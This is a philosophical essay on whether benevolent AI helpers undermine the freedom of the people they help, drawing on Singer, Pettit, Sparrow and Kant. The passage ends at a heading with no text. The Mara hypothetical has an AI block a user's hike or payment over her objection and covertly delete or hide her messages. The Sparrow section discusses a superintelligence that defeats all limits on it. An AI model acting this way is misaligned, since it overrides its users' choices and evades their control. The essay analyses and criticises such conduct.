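# Protecting the liberty of people helped by benevolent AI systems

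## Why institutional aid protects both helpers and the people they help

An AI rescuer is an AI system that can detect people's needs at any time and act on them while giving up almost nothing itself. It might detect the onset of a heart attack, a missed rent payment, or that someone is about to send her savings to a fraudster. Such help would often benefit people, but it might also make them less free. This concern predates AI, since help from churches, charities, rich neighbours and states has often come with power over the people they helped.

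Modern societies provide much of their aid through institutions such as pension offices, ambulance services and public hospitals. These institutions protect individual helpers from endless demands on their time and money, and protect recipients from having to depend on whoever happens to take an interest in them. An AI rescuer hardly needs the first protection, so if helpers' comfort were the only reason to provide aid through institutions, there would be little reason to restrain the AI. But if recipients' liberty is also a reason, limits on what the AI may do for people unasked could still serve a purpose.

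### The duty of rescue

The duty of rescue is the moral duty to save someone from serious harm when one can do so at reasonable cost. In its best-known illustration, from *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972), someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a death. Singer defended a strong and a weaker version of a general principle. Under the strong version, anyone who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. The weaker version requires people to prevent only very bad things, and only when they would give up nothing morally significant.

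Singer thought even the weaker version would transform ordinary life, because it applies regardless of how far away the victim is or how many other people could help. He was writing in November 1971, when at least nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter, and he saw no moral difference between helping a neighbour's child ten yards away and helping a stranger ten thousand miles away. Nor did he think other people's inaction reduced a person's obligation. If everyone in comfortable circumstances gave £5, the relief fund would have enough and nobody would be obliged to give more. Because not everyone gives, someone who has given £5 can prevent more suffering by giving another £5, and then faces the same choice again.

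Each rescue, then, requires only a small sacrifice, but there is always another person to rescue. Singer accepted that, in the world as it was, people ought to be "working full time to relieve great suffering". He allowed that helpers who wear themselves out become less effective, but otherwise he took the conclusion as a criticism of ordinary standards of behaviour rather than a fault in his principle.

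Many philosophers have found this too much to accept. In *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"* (2010), Lichtenberg describes the worry that duties to aid, once we admit them, "threaten to take over and invade our lives", because it is hard to limit their growth. The over-demandingness objection, a label she takes from Liam Murphy, holds that a reasonable morality cannot require people to make very large sacrifices of their own well-being, or leave them unable to live their lives as their own. Lichtenberg doubts that any theory can specify precisely how much a person must give, and adds that every plausible theory includes some way to excuse people who fall short.

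### Handing the work to institutions

One answer to the objection is an institutional division of moral labour, in which institutions carry most duties of aid. Individuals support those institutions and are otherwise free to lead their own lives. Several philosophers have defended versions of this arrangement, for reasons that only partly overlap.

Henry Shue gives the most practical reasons for institutional aid. *Mediating Duties* (1988) argues that although every child has a right to food, it does not follow that every adult has a duty to feed every child, since no adult could. Duties not to harm can be universal because one person can avoid harming anyone, but duties that take money and labour have to be shared out, and Shue wants a way of assigning them that is not arbitrary. He also thinks the same effort achieves much more when institutions organise it than when individuals contribute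 separately.

According to Cohen's (1993) review of Thomas Nagel's *Equality and Partiality* (1991), each person has a personal standpoint, full of particular attachments and projects, which conflicts with an impersonal standpoint they can also take up, from which every life matters equally. A legitimate political system has to satisfy both, so that nobody living under it can reasonably object that it gives their interests too little weight or demands too much of them. Institutions meet the impersonal demands through how they allocate resources, and they leave people room for private pursuits. Nagel saw a difficulty in this, because institutions need the support of the people whose motives they shape, and he thought democratic politics encourages citizens to use public institutions for private advantage.

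Samuel Scheffler sees the division as a way to accommodate the variety of things people value. Society's major institutions have the task of securing justice and equality. When they succeed, individuals can honour the values of small-scale personal relationships without compromising their commitment to justice, as Porter (2011) explains in a review of Scheffler's *Equality and Tradition*. In the symposium by Scheffler and Munoz-Dardé, Scheffler denies that the idea is a defence of economic self-interest.

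Robert Goodin's *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995) gives the fullest account of how institutional aid relieves helpers. Goodin describes the endless demand for help as a "bottomless pit", either because a single good deed may require too great a sacrifice to ask of anyone or because small ones may be needed too often. Goodin traces much of the problem to a lack of coordination. Conscientious people rightly fear that others will shirk and leave them with far more than their share. A collective body can make everyone contribute, and a burden that looked endless to one person may then be manageable. Goodin concludes that when individuals can fairly plead that a task is not their job, the group has a strict duty to make it somebody's job, and that ultimate responsibility usually falls on the state.

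Institutional aid gives helpers respite. A taxpayer who helps fund an ambulance service doesn't have to patrol the streets looking for people who have collapsed. Institutional aid also spares helpers mental effort. Lichtenberg points out that people who try to do right on their own have to find out which actions help or harm, then keep remembering to act on what they found. Her example is San Francisco's ban on plastic bags in supermarkets and chain pharmacies, which relieved shoppers of the research and much of the vigilance.

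### A helper that does not tire

The argument for respite is that small demands on a helper add up. An hour-long rescue is a modest request, but ten thousand of them would take more than a year without sleep, and Singer had millions of needs in mind. The total demand is unreasonable because it crowds out the helper's work, friendships and rest.

For an AI rescuer, the number of people in need remains large, but the burden of helping each one nearly disappears. Copies of one system can help many people at once, and none of them gives up time with family to do it. Lichtenberg writes that most people would agree that a cost of $10,000 lessens someone's responsibility to aid the homeless. By the same reasoning, a helper that gives up almost nothing has hardly any excuse. Singer's one practical allowance, for helpers who wear themselves out, no longer applies either. If the helper has no personal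 standpoint to protect, Nagel's reconciliation is unnecessary on the helper's side. *Institutions and the Demands of Justice* (Murphy 1998) treats the institutional division of labour as a practical device for limiting the burden on individuals, so the reason for it weakens as that burden shrinks.

People pay for the computing an AI system uses, so "almost no cost to itself" does not mean no cost to anyone. If an AI system turned out to have interests of its own, part of the excuse would return. It is also debatable whether an AI system can owe duties at all. If it cannot, the duty falls on the people who build and run it, and they can hardly excuse themselves by saying the software is exhausted.

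The need to coordinate helpers is a reason for institutions even when no helper gets tired. Goodin observes that a second helper's efforts may be superfluous or may obstruct the first, and that once a task belongs to someone, there are good reasons not to trespass on that person's "moral preserve". Two tireless AI systems could easily get in each other's way if, for example, one tried to pay a bill from an account the other had just frozen. But this reason only supports giving the job to a particular helper, which might be a single well-organised AI system. Moreover, the "moral preserve" belongs to the helper assigned the task and does not by itself give the recipient any say.

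### Rules that protect the recipient

A pensioner might prefer a state pension to a generous neighbour's help, even if the neighbour would never tire of giving it. The Christian Science Monitor's *A voice for the weak and needy* quotes Michael Ignatieff's remark in *The Needs of Strangers* that the old-age pensioners on his street depend on the state and not on him, "and we are both glad of it". Ignatieff's gladness is easy to explain as relief from having to support them. The pensioners are presumably glad that they don't have to stay on good terms with him in order to eat. Ignatieff also saw a drawback, which is that the same arrangement "walls us off from each other".

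Opponents of the welfare state wanted people to be self-reliant, which in practice, Goodin argues in *Self-Reliance Versus the Welfare State*, meant relying on their families. Families necessarily have discretion over the resources that their members need. A son can pay his mother's rent this month and refuse the next, or pay on condition that she gives up the dog. The pensioners gain because officials who administer welfare rights need not have that kind of control. Goodin's book *Reasons for Welfare*, according to Booktopia's description, justifies the welfare state chiefly as a way to protect needy people from exploitation by those who have discretionary control over resources they need.

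On this view, public rules limit who may enter a recipient's life, on what grounds and on what terms. A housing officer may look into a tenant's income because the tenant has applied for a benefit, but a curious neighbour who means equally well may not. The officer works from a published list of conditions and cannot add others, such as churchgoing. The tenant can find out beforehand what she is due and can appeal if she does not receive it. Welfare offices often fall short of this, and Goodin claims only that officials can do without the discretion that families cannot avoid having.

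Nagel's test of legitimacy also gives the recipient some standing. The use of state power, in the words that Cohen quotes, should be "capable of being authorized by each citizen", and the citizens include those who receive aid. The test does not depend on how much effort it takes to exercise power, so a tireless benefactor would still have to meet it, at least if its power over people's lives came to resemble a state's.

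### How an AI rescuer differs from a passing stranger

Most people's intuitions about rescue come from cases like the pond, where a stranger who knows only that a child is drowning pulls her out and leaves. An AI rescuer is always there, so it never misses an emergency, but it can also step in at any other time. It knows far more about the recipient than the stranger does, including her pulse and her bank balance. Helping takes it almost no effort, so it lacks the usual deterrent to meddling. It may be far better than the recipient at foreseeing dangers and arranging matters around her. It may also look after millions of people at once, so that a single decision about when to intervene becomes, in effect, a policy for all of them.

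An imaginary case illustrates these differences. Mara is 58 and lives alone. She has heart disease and debts, and she likes hiking by herself. An AI system has access to her phone, bank account and watch.

- In version 1, Mara asks the system for help with her rent.
- In version 2, she collapses, and the system calls an ambulance although she has never instructed it to.
- In version 3, the system blocks a hike or a payment that she insists on.
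- In version 4, the system could step in at any time, but for ten years it does not.

Mara asks for help only in version 1. The ambulance is unrequested help, meaning help given without the recipient's request or prior permission. Blocking the hike is also unrequested, but in that case Mara is awake and objecting. This is paternalism, which means putting one's own judgment in place of another person's, usually for their good, in matters that are theirs to decide.

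It is also interference, which means removing, replacing or misrepresenting one of a person's options, or credibly threatening to do so. A system that left the trail open to Mara but gave her a false storm warning would still interfere with her.

Independence, in the Kantian sense, means not being subject to another person's choice in setting and pursuing one's own ends. Someone can lack it even if nobody has stopped her from doing anything, for instance if she may hike only as long as someone else allows it.

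Domination means being subject to another agent's power to interfere at will, whether or not that agent uses it. In version 4, Mara goes ten years without any interference, but she may still be dominated, depending on what besides the system's own good will keeps it from interfering.

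## The republican view that unchecked power reduces freedom even when it is kind

Republicans hold that if only the AI system's goodwill has kept it from interfering with Mara for ten years, she has been less free throughout. Republicanism here means a school of political philosophy, not a party, and it takes its idea of freedom from ancient Rome, where the opposite of a free person was a slave, and a slave with an easy-going master was still a slave. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, has done the most to turn this idea into a modern theory.

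### Latitude is not liberty

Pettit set out a three-part definition of domination in his book *Republicanism* (1997), which Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes. One party dominates another to the extent that:

1. it is able to interfere with the other;
2. it can do so arbitrarily;
3. the interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make.

Interference is arbitrary when the decision rests with the interferer alone and nothing forces him to consider what the other person wants or needs. Arbitrary interference can still be predictable and well meant. Pettit now prefers "uncontrolled" to "arbitrary", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, which also gives one of his examples. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads.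 When Bob refuses to return them sooner, he interferes with her but doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions and has to answer to her.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, keeps this structure and says more about interference. Someone can interfere by force, by setting the agenda so that an option never comes up, or by manipulating how another person sees her options. Attaching a penalty to an option also counts, because speaking freely is a different option from speaking and losing one's job for it. The dominating agent has to know that it has the power to interfere, but the person subject to that power need not know. If she finds out years later that someone could have interfered in her most important choices, she learns that she was less free than she had thought.

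The case of the kindly master shows why republicans care about unused power. Suppose a master may legally whip his slaves whenever he likes but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is just the absence of interference, his slaves are fairly free, and freer than a cruel master's slaves. On this view, a slave even becomes freer as he gets better at reading his master's moods and staying on his good side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that the skilful slave is better off, but many people find it hard to believe that he has gained freedom. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that he hated slavery itself and "not its mere incidents".

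Isaiah Berlin, who gave the best-known account of freedom as non-interference, compared options to doors. He thought a person is free only if every door is open, including those she doesn't want to go through. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close them. Even if a doorkeeper lets everyone through, they still depend on his willingness to do so.

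Pettit's modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out at election time but lets her say what she likes. Pettit says she has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks with permission that the employer could withdraw. He makes a similar point about Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Even if Torvald had only goodwill towards his wife and regretted the power that the law gives him over her, he would still have that power, and only a change in the law or the culture could remove it.

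### Basic liberties and the eyeball test

Almost anyone can spoil some of almost anyone else's choices, so Pettit uses the idea of basic liberties to pick out the cases that make a person unfree. Basic liberties are the choices that matter for living well in a particular society. His examples include managing one's own affairs, associating with other people, moving house and entering into contracts. Everyone must be able to exercise these liberties at the same time, so nobody has a basic liberty to drive on whichever side of the road they like. The list of basic liberties changes with culture and technology.

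Basic liberties are broad and cover the narrower choices within them. Pettit points out that someone who has the liberty to say what she thinks thereby has the liberty to convey a particular message, as long as it doesn't undermine other people's liberties.

A person's basic liberties also need protection, and Pettit judges whether she has enough of it by what he calls the eyeball test. She is free if she can look other people in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on their power to interfere. The test depends on whether she has such a reason, not on how she feels or acts. A slave who defiantly stares down his master is still unfree, and a timid woman isn't made unfree by cringing before someone who can't touch her. A person also doesn't fail the test by deferring to someone because she wants their affection.

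### How a helper could dominate

It is not obvious how this applies to help, because interference removes options or makes them worse, whereas help usually adds them. If the AI system offers to pay Mara's rent, she keeps every option she had and can also accept the money. Pettit agrees in a footnote that an offer a person can reject merely adds an option, but he writes that one she cannot reject reduces her freedom as a penalty would, however welcome it is. Refusing to help does not look like interference either, since a neighbour who has never paid Mara's rent has taken nothing from her.

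One answer starts from the recipient's need, and Taylor's *Donation without Domination* quotes two versions of it. Frank Lovett argued in 2010 that people cannot treat their basic needs as optional, so those who can't meet them alone come to depend on someone who can. He thinks this dependence is itself domination if the benefactor may withhold help arbitrarily. Pettit argued in 1997 that need changes how the recipient behaves. Someone who desperately needs a particular rich benefactor won't complain about that person's petty interference and will be "disposed to placate them at any cost".

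For Lovett, then, it is enough that the AI system could stop paying Mara's rent whenever it chose. On Pettit's version, that power matters because it leaves her unable to object to other things, such as questions about whom she sees. Lovett's version covers more cases, but it stretches the idea of interference or abandons it. Tom O'Shea has argued for going beyond interference in medicine, where a sick person can be at the mercy of people who simply fail to help, for example by not driving someone who has trouble getting about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), he calls this "assistive arbitrary power".

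Taylor gives a historical example of generosity combined with control. In the early 1880s George Pullman built a company town in Illinois and provided his workers with indoor plumbing, smallpox vaccination and free schools. Their living conditions were far better than those of most working-class families. But Pullman also banned alcohol, had homes inspected for cleanliness, restricted speech and the press, and allowed only one church, which he owned. He kept out other charities, which might have given his workers another source of help.

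Pullman's ban on rivals suggests that the danger comes from depending on one particular benefactor. Pettit conceded in 2012 that the needy might escape domination if benefactors were under pressure to help, or were so numerous that nobody relied on any one of them. Taylor bases a scheme of competing charities on that concession.

Mara could have reason to placate an AI rescuer even if it doesn't care about flattery. If it might decide that she doesn't need help with her rent because she buys expensive hiking boots, she has a reason to hide the purchase by paying in cash.

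The other answer applies even to people who need nothing, because many of the abilities used to rescue people can also be used to block their choices. A system that watches Mara's account for fraud and can stop a transfer to a swindler can also stop a transfer to her nephew. One that can tell from her phone that she has collapsed on a trail can also tell that she has set off for it. Marilyn Friedman made a similar point about carers, who could infect a wound instead of cleaning it, or throw someone down the stairs instead of helping her up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she meant this as an objection to Pettit, because his view makes loving carers look suspect. Her point also shows how a helper can gain a power to interfere without seeking it.

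How much power an AI rescuer gains in this way depends partly on its design. Its makers could let it pay money into Mara's account without letting it block payments out, or allow her watch to call an ambulance and do nothing else. Persuasion is harder to limit like this, because a system that can talk her out of trusting a fraudster can probably also talk her out of going on a hike.

### Sparrow's argument about friendly AI

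Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually every domain. He starts from a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made in 1970, that if we're lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligence conclude that we must make sure it is friendly. Sparrow argues that a friendly one would still be our master. His argument can be set out in four steps:

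1. A person is unfree if another agent can interfere arbitrarily in her choices, even if it never does.
2. A superintelligent AI could interfere in people's choices, and they would be unable to stop it.
3. Making the AI friendly affects what it wants to do and leaves its power intact.
4. Therefore, people living alongside a friendly superintelligence would be unfree.

One objection to the third step is that Pettit defines arbitrary power as power that need not track people's interests, so the power of a friendly AI that interferes only in their interests might seem not to be arbitrary. Sparrow replies that a dictator who interferes only for his subjects' good is still a dictator. For Sparrow, the dictator's power is arbitrary unless something makes him serve his subjects' interests, which requires that they be able to contest and resist his decisions.

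Sparrow denies that a friendly AI could protect people's freedom just by asking what they want and carrying out their wishes, like an executive that leaves legislating to them. He sees some merit in the idea and accepts that AI can often serve as a tool. But a government must justify its actions in terms that citizens accept, and it must lose its power if they remain unconvinced. As a last resort, they can overthrow it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence able to outwit every attempt to limit it, so the AI would still decide whether to follow their wishes.

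Some proposals for friendly AI go further and promise a system that will never want to harm people. Sparrow admits that this case strains republican intuitions, but he thinks such a system would still dominate us because it could harm us if it wanted to. We would be free only if it were unable to act against human interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to. Sparrow grants that a true inability would be enough, but he finds it unclear whether a system with such limits would count as an agent, and he doubts that people could impose them on a superintelligence. He also worries that permanently setting the AI's motives could preserve a mistaken idea of people's interests.

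These doubts don't all support his conclusion. If a system with built-in limits would not be an agent, then on Pettit's theory it could not dominate anyone either, though the people who run it might. The worry about making a mistake permanent is serious but mainly about safety. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit has allowed that an internal limit can reduce domination if it truly disables the agent, as a deep-seated neurosis might.

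The second premise matters most for AI rescuers in general. Sparrow takes it from the literature on superintelligence and says he struggles to form an opinion on whether superintelligence will be built. The system that looks after Mara could be far weaker than that. If her bank can cut off the system's access in an afternoon, and has to do so when she asks, she is not in the position of Minsky's pets.

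Sparrow concludes that concern for freedom gives us strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. This conclusion depends on a further judgment about how much freedom is worth. He accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular.

### The problem of the stronger neighbour

If an unused power to interfere is enough to make someone a dominator, dominators may be very common. A very strong man could overpower most of his neighbours, and a gifted talker could persuade gullible people to part with their savings. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination". If domination is everywhere, it is hard to see why it is a serious injustice or what anyone could do about it.

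Friedman's solution is to count only actual or attempted interference as domination. Victoria Costa raises a strong objection: a woman who avoids her husband's violence by constantly humouring him would then not be dominated, although she lives much as Pettit's supplicant does.

Pettit himself replies that freedom requires adequate security, not absolute security. People need enough protection to pass the eyeball test, and some of it can come from sources other than the law. Social norms, or the prospect that others will shun him, may keep a rich man from using some of his powers. Mara's muscular neighbour is still strong enough to hurt her, but she can look him in the eye because he would probably go to prison if he attacked her, and everyone on the street would know why.

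Pettit also distinguishes having the power to interfere from the possibility of acquiring it. The neighbours might one day band together against Mara, but until they are in a position to do so, no group of them dominates her. Likewise, a future update might let her AI system freeze her bank account. The likelier this is, the more reason there is for concern, but the system doesn't have that power over her yet.

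Ian Shapiro supports the objection with the example of Joseph McCarthy, the American senator who hunted communists in the 1950s. McCarthy had the same power over Americans on the right and on the left, but only those on the left had much to fear. Shapiro concludes that the disposition of the powerful matters too. Pettit can accept part of this, since he thinks people have a reason to worry about interference in proportion to how likely it is. But he holds that being under someone's power is a separate reason to worry, which remains even when interference is very unlikely. Critics who think only the likelihood matters will say he is counting the same risk twice.

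Pettit's reply works for the neighbour because he can go to prison for what he does and has to go on living among people who know about it. An AI rescuer may face nothing comparable. It may not care what anyone thinks of it, and Mara may be unable to tell that it has hidden a message from her or nudged her towards a particular doctor. Unless someone else can detect such acts and stop or penalise them, the checks that make the strong neighbour harmless do little to protect her from the system.

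A stranger who wades into a pond to save a child could hold her under instead, but his power over her lasts a minute or two. Pettit distinguishes power that comes from a passing opportunity, such as a mugger's, from power that rests on a lasting inequality. An AI rescuer that is always present would have the second kind.

### Small acts of help

Because the theory protects only basic liberties, it doesn't count much everyday help as a threat to freedom. Suppose the AI system moves Mara's dental reminder from noon to nine, takes the last free seat in a café for her, or switches her to a cheaper brand of light bulb. This may annoy her, and may even take away an option she would have liked. But people don't need control over such details to live as equals, and Pettit says that they may not need protection against interference that imposes only trivial penalties. Offers and accurate information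 also fall outside the theory, because they leave all her options open. This is the case when the system tells her truthfully that the trail is icy.

Some acts that take only a second are not small in this sense. If the system deletes one message from Mara's sister because the two always quarrel, it interferes with Mara's freedom to associate with whom she likes. Many trivial acts could also together reduce her freedom. Managing one's own affairs is on Pettit's list of basic liberties, and a system that quietly rearranged every appointment, purchase and journey might leave Mara with little to manage. Pettit doesn't say how many such acts it would take. One question to ask, based on the eyeball test, is whether she could tell the system to stop and be sure that it would.

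### The verdict on Mara

In version 1, the system doesn't interfere with Mara when she asks for help with her rent. She is free to turn the money down or stop asking for it. But the system may still dominate her if she can't get the money anywhere else and it is allowed to refuse her for any reason. Another source of help would remedy this, as would a claim that the system must honour.

The ambulance in version 2 is also easier to accept than its lack of permission might suggest, because Pettit's 1997 definition concerns choices that a person is in a position to make. Mara is unconscious and can't choose between going to hospital and staying where she is, and the rescue may well restore her ability to choose. Republicans would instead ask what else the system is allowed to do.

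Pettit gives the example of a local council that hires life-savers who have plans for particular emergencies, such as a swimmer being carried out to sea or getting a cramp in deep water. The life-savers would dominate beachgoers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Mara's system resembles life-savers who keep to their plans if all it may do is call an ambulance when her pulse stops. Letting it also decide whether her heart is strong enough for hiking would make it more like life-savers who can order anyone out of the water.

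In version 3, the system uses that wider power to block a hike or a payment. This interferes with a basic liberty, and if the system can do it at will, it dominates Mara, however good its medical reasons are. It also dominated her before the block, because it already had the same power. The system would instead be interfering under her control if she had set up the block herself, as Andrea did with her keys, and kept the right to cancel it with notice. For example, she might have told the system to hold any payment above £2,000 for a day, even if she begged it not to.

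Republicans differ most sharply over version 4 from people who count only actual or probable interference. Ten years without interference are good evidence that the system is well disposed towards Mara, but they don't show whether anything else restrains it. If she can switch it off, or if an enforced law forbids it to interfere with her choices, it need not dominate her. If only its goodwill has restrained it, republicans would say that she has had latitude for ten years but that the system still dominates her. On this view, Mara is freer in that respect when the system sometimes holds her payments under her own rules than when an unchecked system never interferes with her.

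## The Kantian view that necessities should come as a right and not a favour

Republicans ask who could interfere with Mara and what restrains them. The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant also cared how people obtain what they need to live. On his view, a tenant who receives her rent money as a gift can be less free than one who receives the same amount as a right. If Kant is right, an AI rescuer that gives generously and never stops could still be the wrong source for some kinds of help.

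### A right to independence

Kant's political philosophy starts from a single right that everyone has from birth, the right to independence. It protects each person from being constrained by another's choice, as far as this is compatible with everyone else having the same freedom under universal laws. An independent person decides what to do with her body and her belongings. Illness or bad weather can ruin her plans without making her less independent, because the right concerns only relations between people. *Kant and Dependency Relations* (Varden, 2006) gives the example of someone alone on a desert island, whose actions raise no question of justice.

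The right also doesn't guarantee anyone the means to carry out her plans. Kant distinguishes choosing something, which requires the means to pursue it, from merely wishing for it. If Mara can't afford a boat, a neighbour who declines to buy her one leaves her independence intact. The neighbour may have a moral duty to help people in need, but Varden stresses that no one may force him to carry it out. Kant's reason, in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, is that no external law can make a person adopt a particular intention, such as caring about his neighbours.

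Kant and Pettit both treat slavery as the opposite of freedom, but *Redistribution in the Kantian State* (Mikalsen, 2025) explains how they differ. Pettit objects to people having power over others without being forced to respect their interests and opinions, while Kant objects to one person taking over another's decisions about her own body or property, even if this serves her interests. Mikalsen gives the example of a doctor who treats patients without giving them a chance to consent. Even if the treatment is exactly what they would have wanted, the doctor has drawn them into a purpose they didn't choose.

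Louis-Philippe Hodgson, whom Mikalsen cites, thinks this gives Kant an advantage. Pettit's theory seems to imply that paternalism leaves people free as long as something reliably forces the paternalist to serve their interests. Pettit could reply that people's own judgments must guide those controls. But the criticism applies to one tempting way of regulating AI rescuers. If inspectors checked every intervention in Mara's life and approved only those that benefited her, she would be safer, but she still wouldn't be independent in Kant's sense.

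### From property to public relief

It is surprising that a theory with so little room for need should require the state to support the poor. Yet in a short passage of the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), numbered 6:325–326 in scholarly editions, Kant writes that the government may tax the wealthy to support people who can't meet their "most necessary natural needs". He hardly argues for this. Ernest Weinrib and Arthur Ripstein, two legal philosophers at the University of Toronto, have reconstructed an argument from the rest of the book. In outline, it runs as follows:

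1. People need things outside their own bodies to pursue their ends, so a general ban on owning such things would restrict freedom arbitrarily.
2. When one person acquires something, everyone else comes under a new obligation to leave it alone. Nobody can impose such obligations on others by private say-so, so property rights become conclusive only under a state with public laws and courts.
3. A series of perfectly lawful acquisitions can leave some people rich and others with nothing. The law forbids those with nothing to take what they need, so they can get it only if an owner agrees.
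4. Such people can survive and pursue their ends only by other people's permission. Free and equal people could not jointly authorise a system that puts some of them in that position.
5. The state may therefore enforce property rights only if it also guarantees everyone the basic means of life, and it must raise taxes to do so.

Ripstein supports the third step by imagining a country in which private owners hold all the land. A person without land could not stand anywhere without an owner's permission. *What Properly Belongs to Me* (Allais, 2014) reports his similar argument that the state has to provide public roads, because if every road were private, people could travel only at the discretion of the landowners along the way. Ripstein thinks the destitute depend on people with money in the same way, and compares their position to a serf's. If the owners were generous, the destitute would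 be more comfortable but just as dependent on them.

The fourth step depends on whether a law could express a will that everyone shares, not on a vote, and a desperate person's agreement wouldn't settle that. Kant thinks each person has a duty, which he calls rightful honour, not to let herself become a mere means for others. This duty rules out contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery, and Weinrib argues that it also rules out a legal order that leaves some people's survival to the goodwill of others.

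On this argument, taxing the wealthy to support the poor doesn't take anything to which the wealthy had an unconditional right, because they had a right to exclude others from their property only on condition that the poor were provided for. They owe the tax to the state, which owes support to the poor. The support may be meagre, since Allais reads Kant as requiring only what a person needs to survive. But she thinks it is arguably due whatever the cause of the need, in which case the state could not push someone into an unattractive job by threatening to leave them with nothing.

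Under Singer's duty of rescue, institutions are attractive because helpers have limited time and money. Weinrib and Ripstein's argument doesn't rely on those limits. Varden emphasises that for Kant the state is necessary even if resources are plentiful and nobody ever acts from bad motives. Even if an AI rescuer had perfect motives and unlimited patience, people would still need a public guarantee of necessities that didn't depend on its decisions.

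### Whether the duty fits Kant's theory

Several philosophers doubt that Kant's premises support this conclusion. Bo Fang argues that Kant's concept of right is purely formal and leaves out people's needs and economic circumstances. On this reading, a poor person who accepts a harsh bargain still chooses freely as long as nobody coerces her. Mikalsen replies that poverty under a property system is partly a result of law, since the state decides whose claims to enforce. A private person may ignore someone's need without violating her rights, but the state exists only to secure the conditions of equal freedom, so it can't ignore how its own laws affect those conditions.

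Luke Davies criticises the comparison between poverty and landlessness. He argues that a landless person needs permission even to use her own body, because she has no place of her own to be, whereas a poor person may use what little she has as she likes, although it might not keep her alive. Mikalsen replies that the cases need not match in every respect, and that Davies accepts that the poor depend on the wealthy for the continued use of their means.

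Davies's objection does show how heavily the argument depends on the premise that a person is subject to others' choice when the law lets them withhold what she needs to go on choosing. This premise is plausible when a hungry person stands outside a full shop and the police will arrest her if she takes food. It is much less plausible in a famine when nobody has enough, and Allais accepts that such a case would be different.

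Kant holds that people who can't avoid one another must live under a common government. Brian McKean objects to Weinrib's argument because he doubts that the mere possibility of economic dependence could cancel this duty. Mikalsen thinks McKean has misread Weinrib, who agrees that people must submit to public authority but holds that an arrangement without support for the poor fails to establish that authority.

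*Kantian Right and Poverty Relief* (2014) goes further than these critics and concludes that the only genuinely Kantian way to relieve poverty is through private means. If so, Kantians would have no special objection to an AI system that supported the poor the way a charity does.

Kant didn't think that all dependence was unjust. He wrote that people who rely on another person for their living, such as servants, keep their freedom and equality as human beings. Loriaux, in *Kant on Poverty and Social Justice*, accepts that Kant's treatment of poverty parallels his treatment of slavery, but she finds the parallel in "depersonification", not in dependence itself. The safest version of the argument therefore concerns people who have no legal way to survive except through someone else's generosity. It gives no reason to object to Mara relying on an AI system to plan her journeys or remind her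 about her pills.

### What is wrong with charity

Allais wrote about begging while living in South Africa, where she met beggars on street corners every day. She noticed that people who happily donate to a disaster appeal often feel uneasy when a beggar asks them for five rand. Kant called begging "closely akin to robbery" and thought it showed contempt for oneself. Allais argues that these harsh remarks reflect a concern with social justice. A legitimate state would guarantee everyone the means to survive, so someone who has to beg is already the victim of an injustice.

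Her central claim is that meeting people's basic needs through private charity wrongs them, even though it keeps them alive. She compares such charity to a thief giving a destitute victim a small part of the stolen goods and presenting this as generosity. Even a donor who has stolen nothing presents as a kindness something the recipient had a right to receive.

Allais writes that even if everyone regularly gave generously, people's needs would still be met in the wrong way, because each recipient's survival would depend on someone choosing to give. An AI rescuer could be more reliable than any human donor. It would relieve its recipients' hunger and perhaps much of their anxiety, but by her argument it still wouldn't give them what they were due.

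One beggar near Allais's home wears a clown hat and sometimes begs on his knees. People who collect for charity in clown costumes don't degrade themselves in the same way, so she concludes that the main problem is that he has to ask strangers to choose whether he will eat, rather than the costume. A smartphone application could let him beg without kneeling, but he would still have to ask strangers for food.

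A passer-by can't repair a public injustice in a private encounter, but Allais accepts that severe need is still a reason to help, and that refusing doesn't show the beggar more respect. Donors may have no right to expect gratitude. Her argument therefore doesn't require an AI system to let people go hungry in a country with no public relief. It does imply that the system's gifts would leave an injustice in place, and that the state couldn't use them as an excuse for doing nothing.

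### Two ways to pay Mara's rent

Suppose Mara is £200 short every month. In one arrangement, the law entitles tenants in her position to a housing benefit of £200. An AI system tells her about it, completes the claim when she agrees, and appeals if the office wrongly turns her down. In the other, a company's AI system pays her £200 from a private fund at its own discretion.

Mara's bank balance is the same in both cases. But with the benefit, she can read the rule that entitles her to the money and go to a tribunal if she doesn't get it. If the AI system breaks down, she can claim through an adviser or fill in the form herself. With the private fund, the system might decide next month that a younger tenant needs the money more. Even if that decision were wise, Mara would have lost her rent because of a choice she had no standing to challenge.

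The first payment is an entitlement because of the law behind it, so the same software could provide either an entitlement or a favour. A government could hire the company's system to pay benefits under public rules. But a system that helped with claims could gain discretion if officials approved whatever it recommended and it used secret criteria to decide which claims to submit. The tenants would then have legal rights but need the system's favour to use them.

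If the company contracted to pay Mara £200 a month for a year, she could sue it for stopping early, so the payments would not be favours during that year. But she would depend on its goodwill again when the contract ended. Ripstein, whom Allais quotes, argues that enforceable property rights create this kind of dependence, and that any solution therefore has to be institutional too.

The benefit also belongs to Mara, which limits how the system may help her get it. If the system claimed it in her name without asking, it would be using her right for a purpose she hadn't chosen. She might prefer to borrow from her sister, or to keep her medical history from the housing office. Telling her about the benefit leaves that choice to her.

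### Private kindness and paternal government

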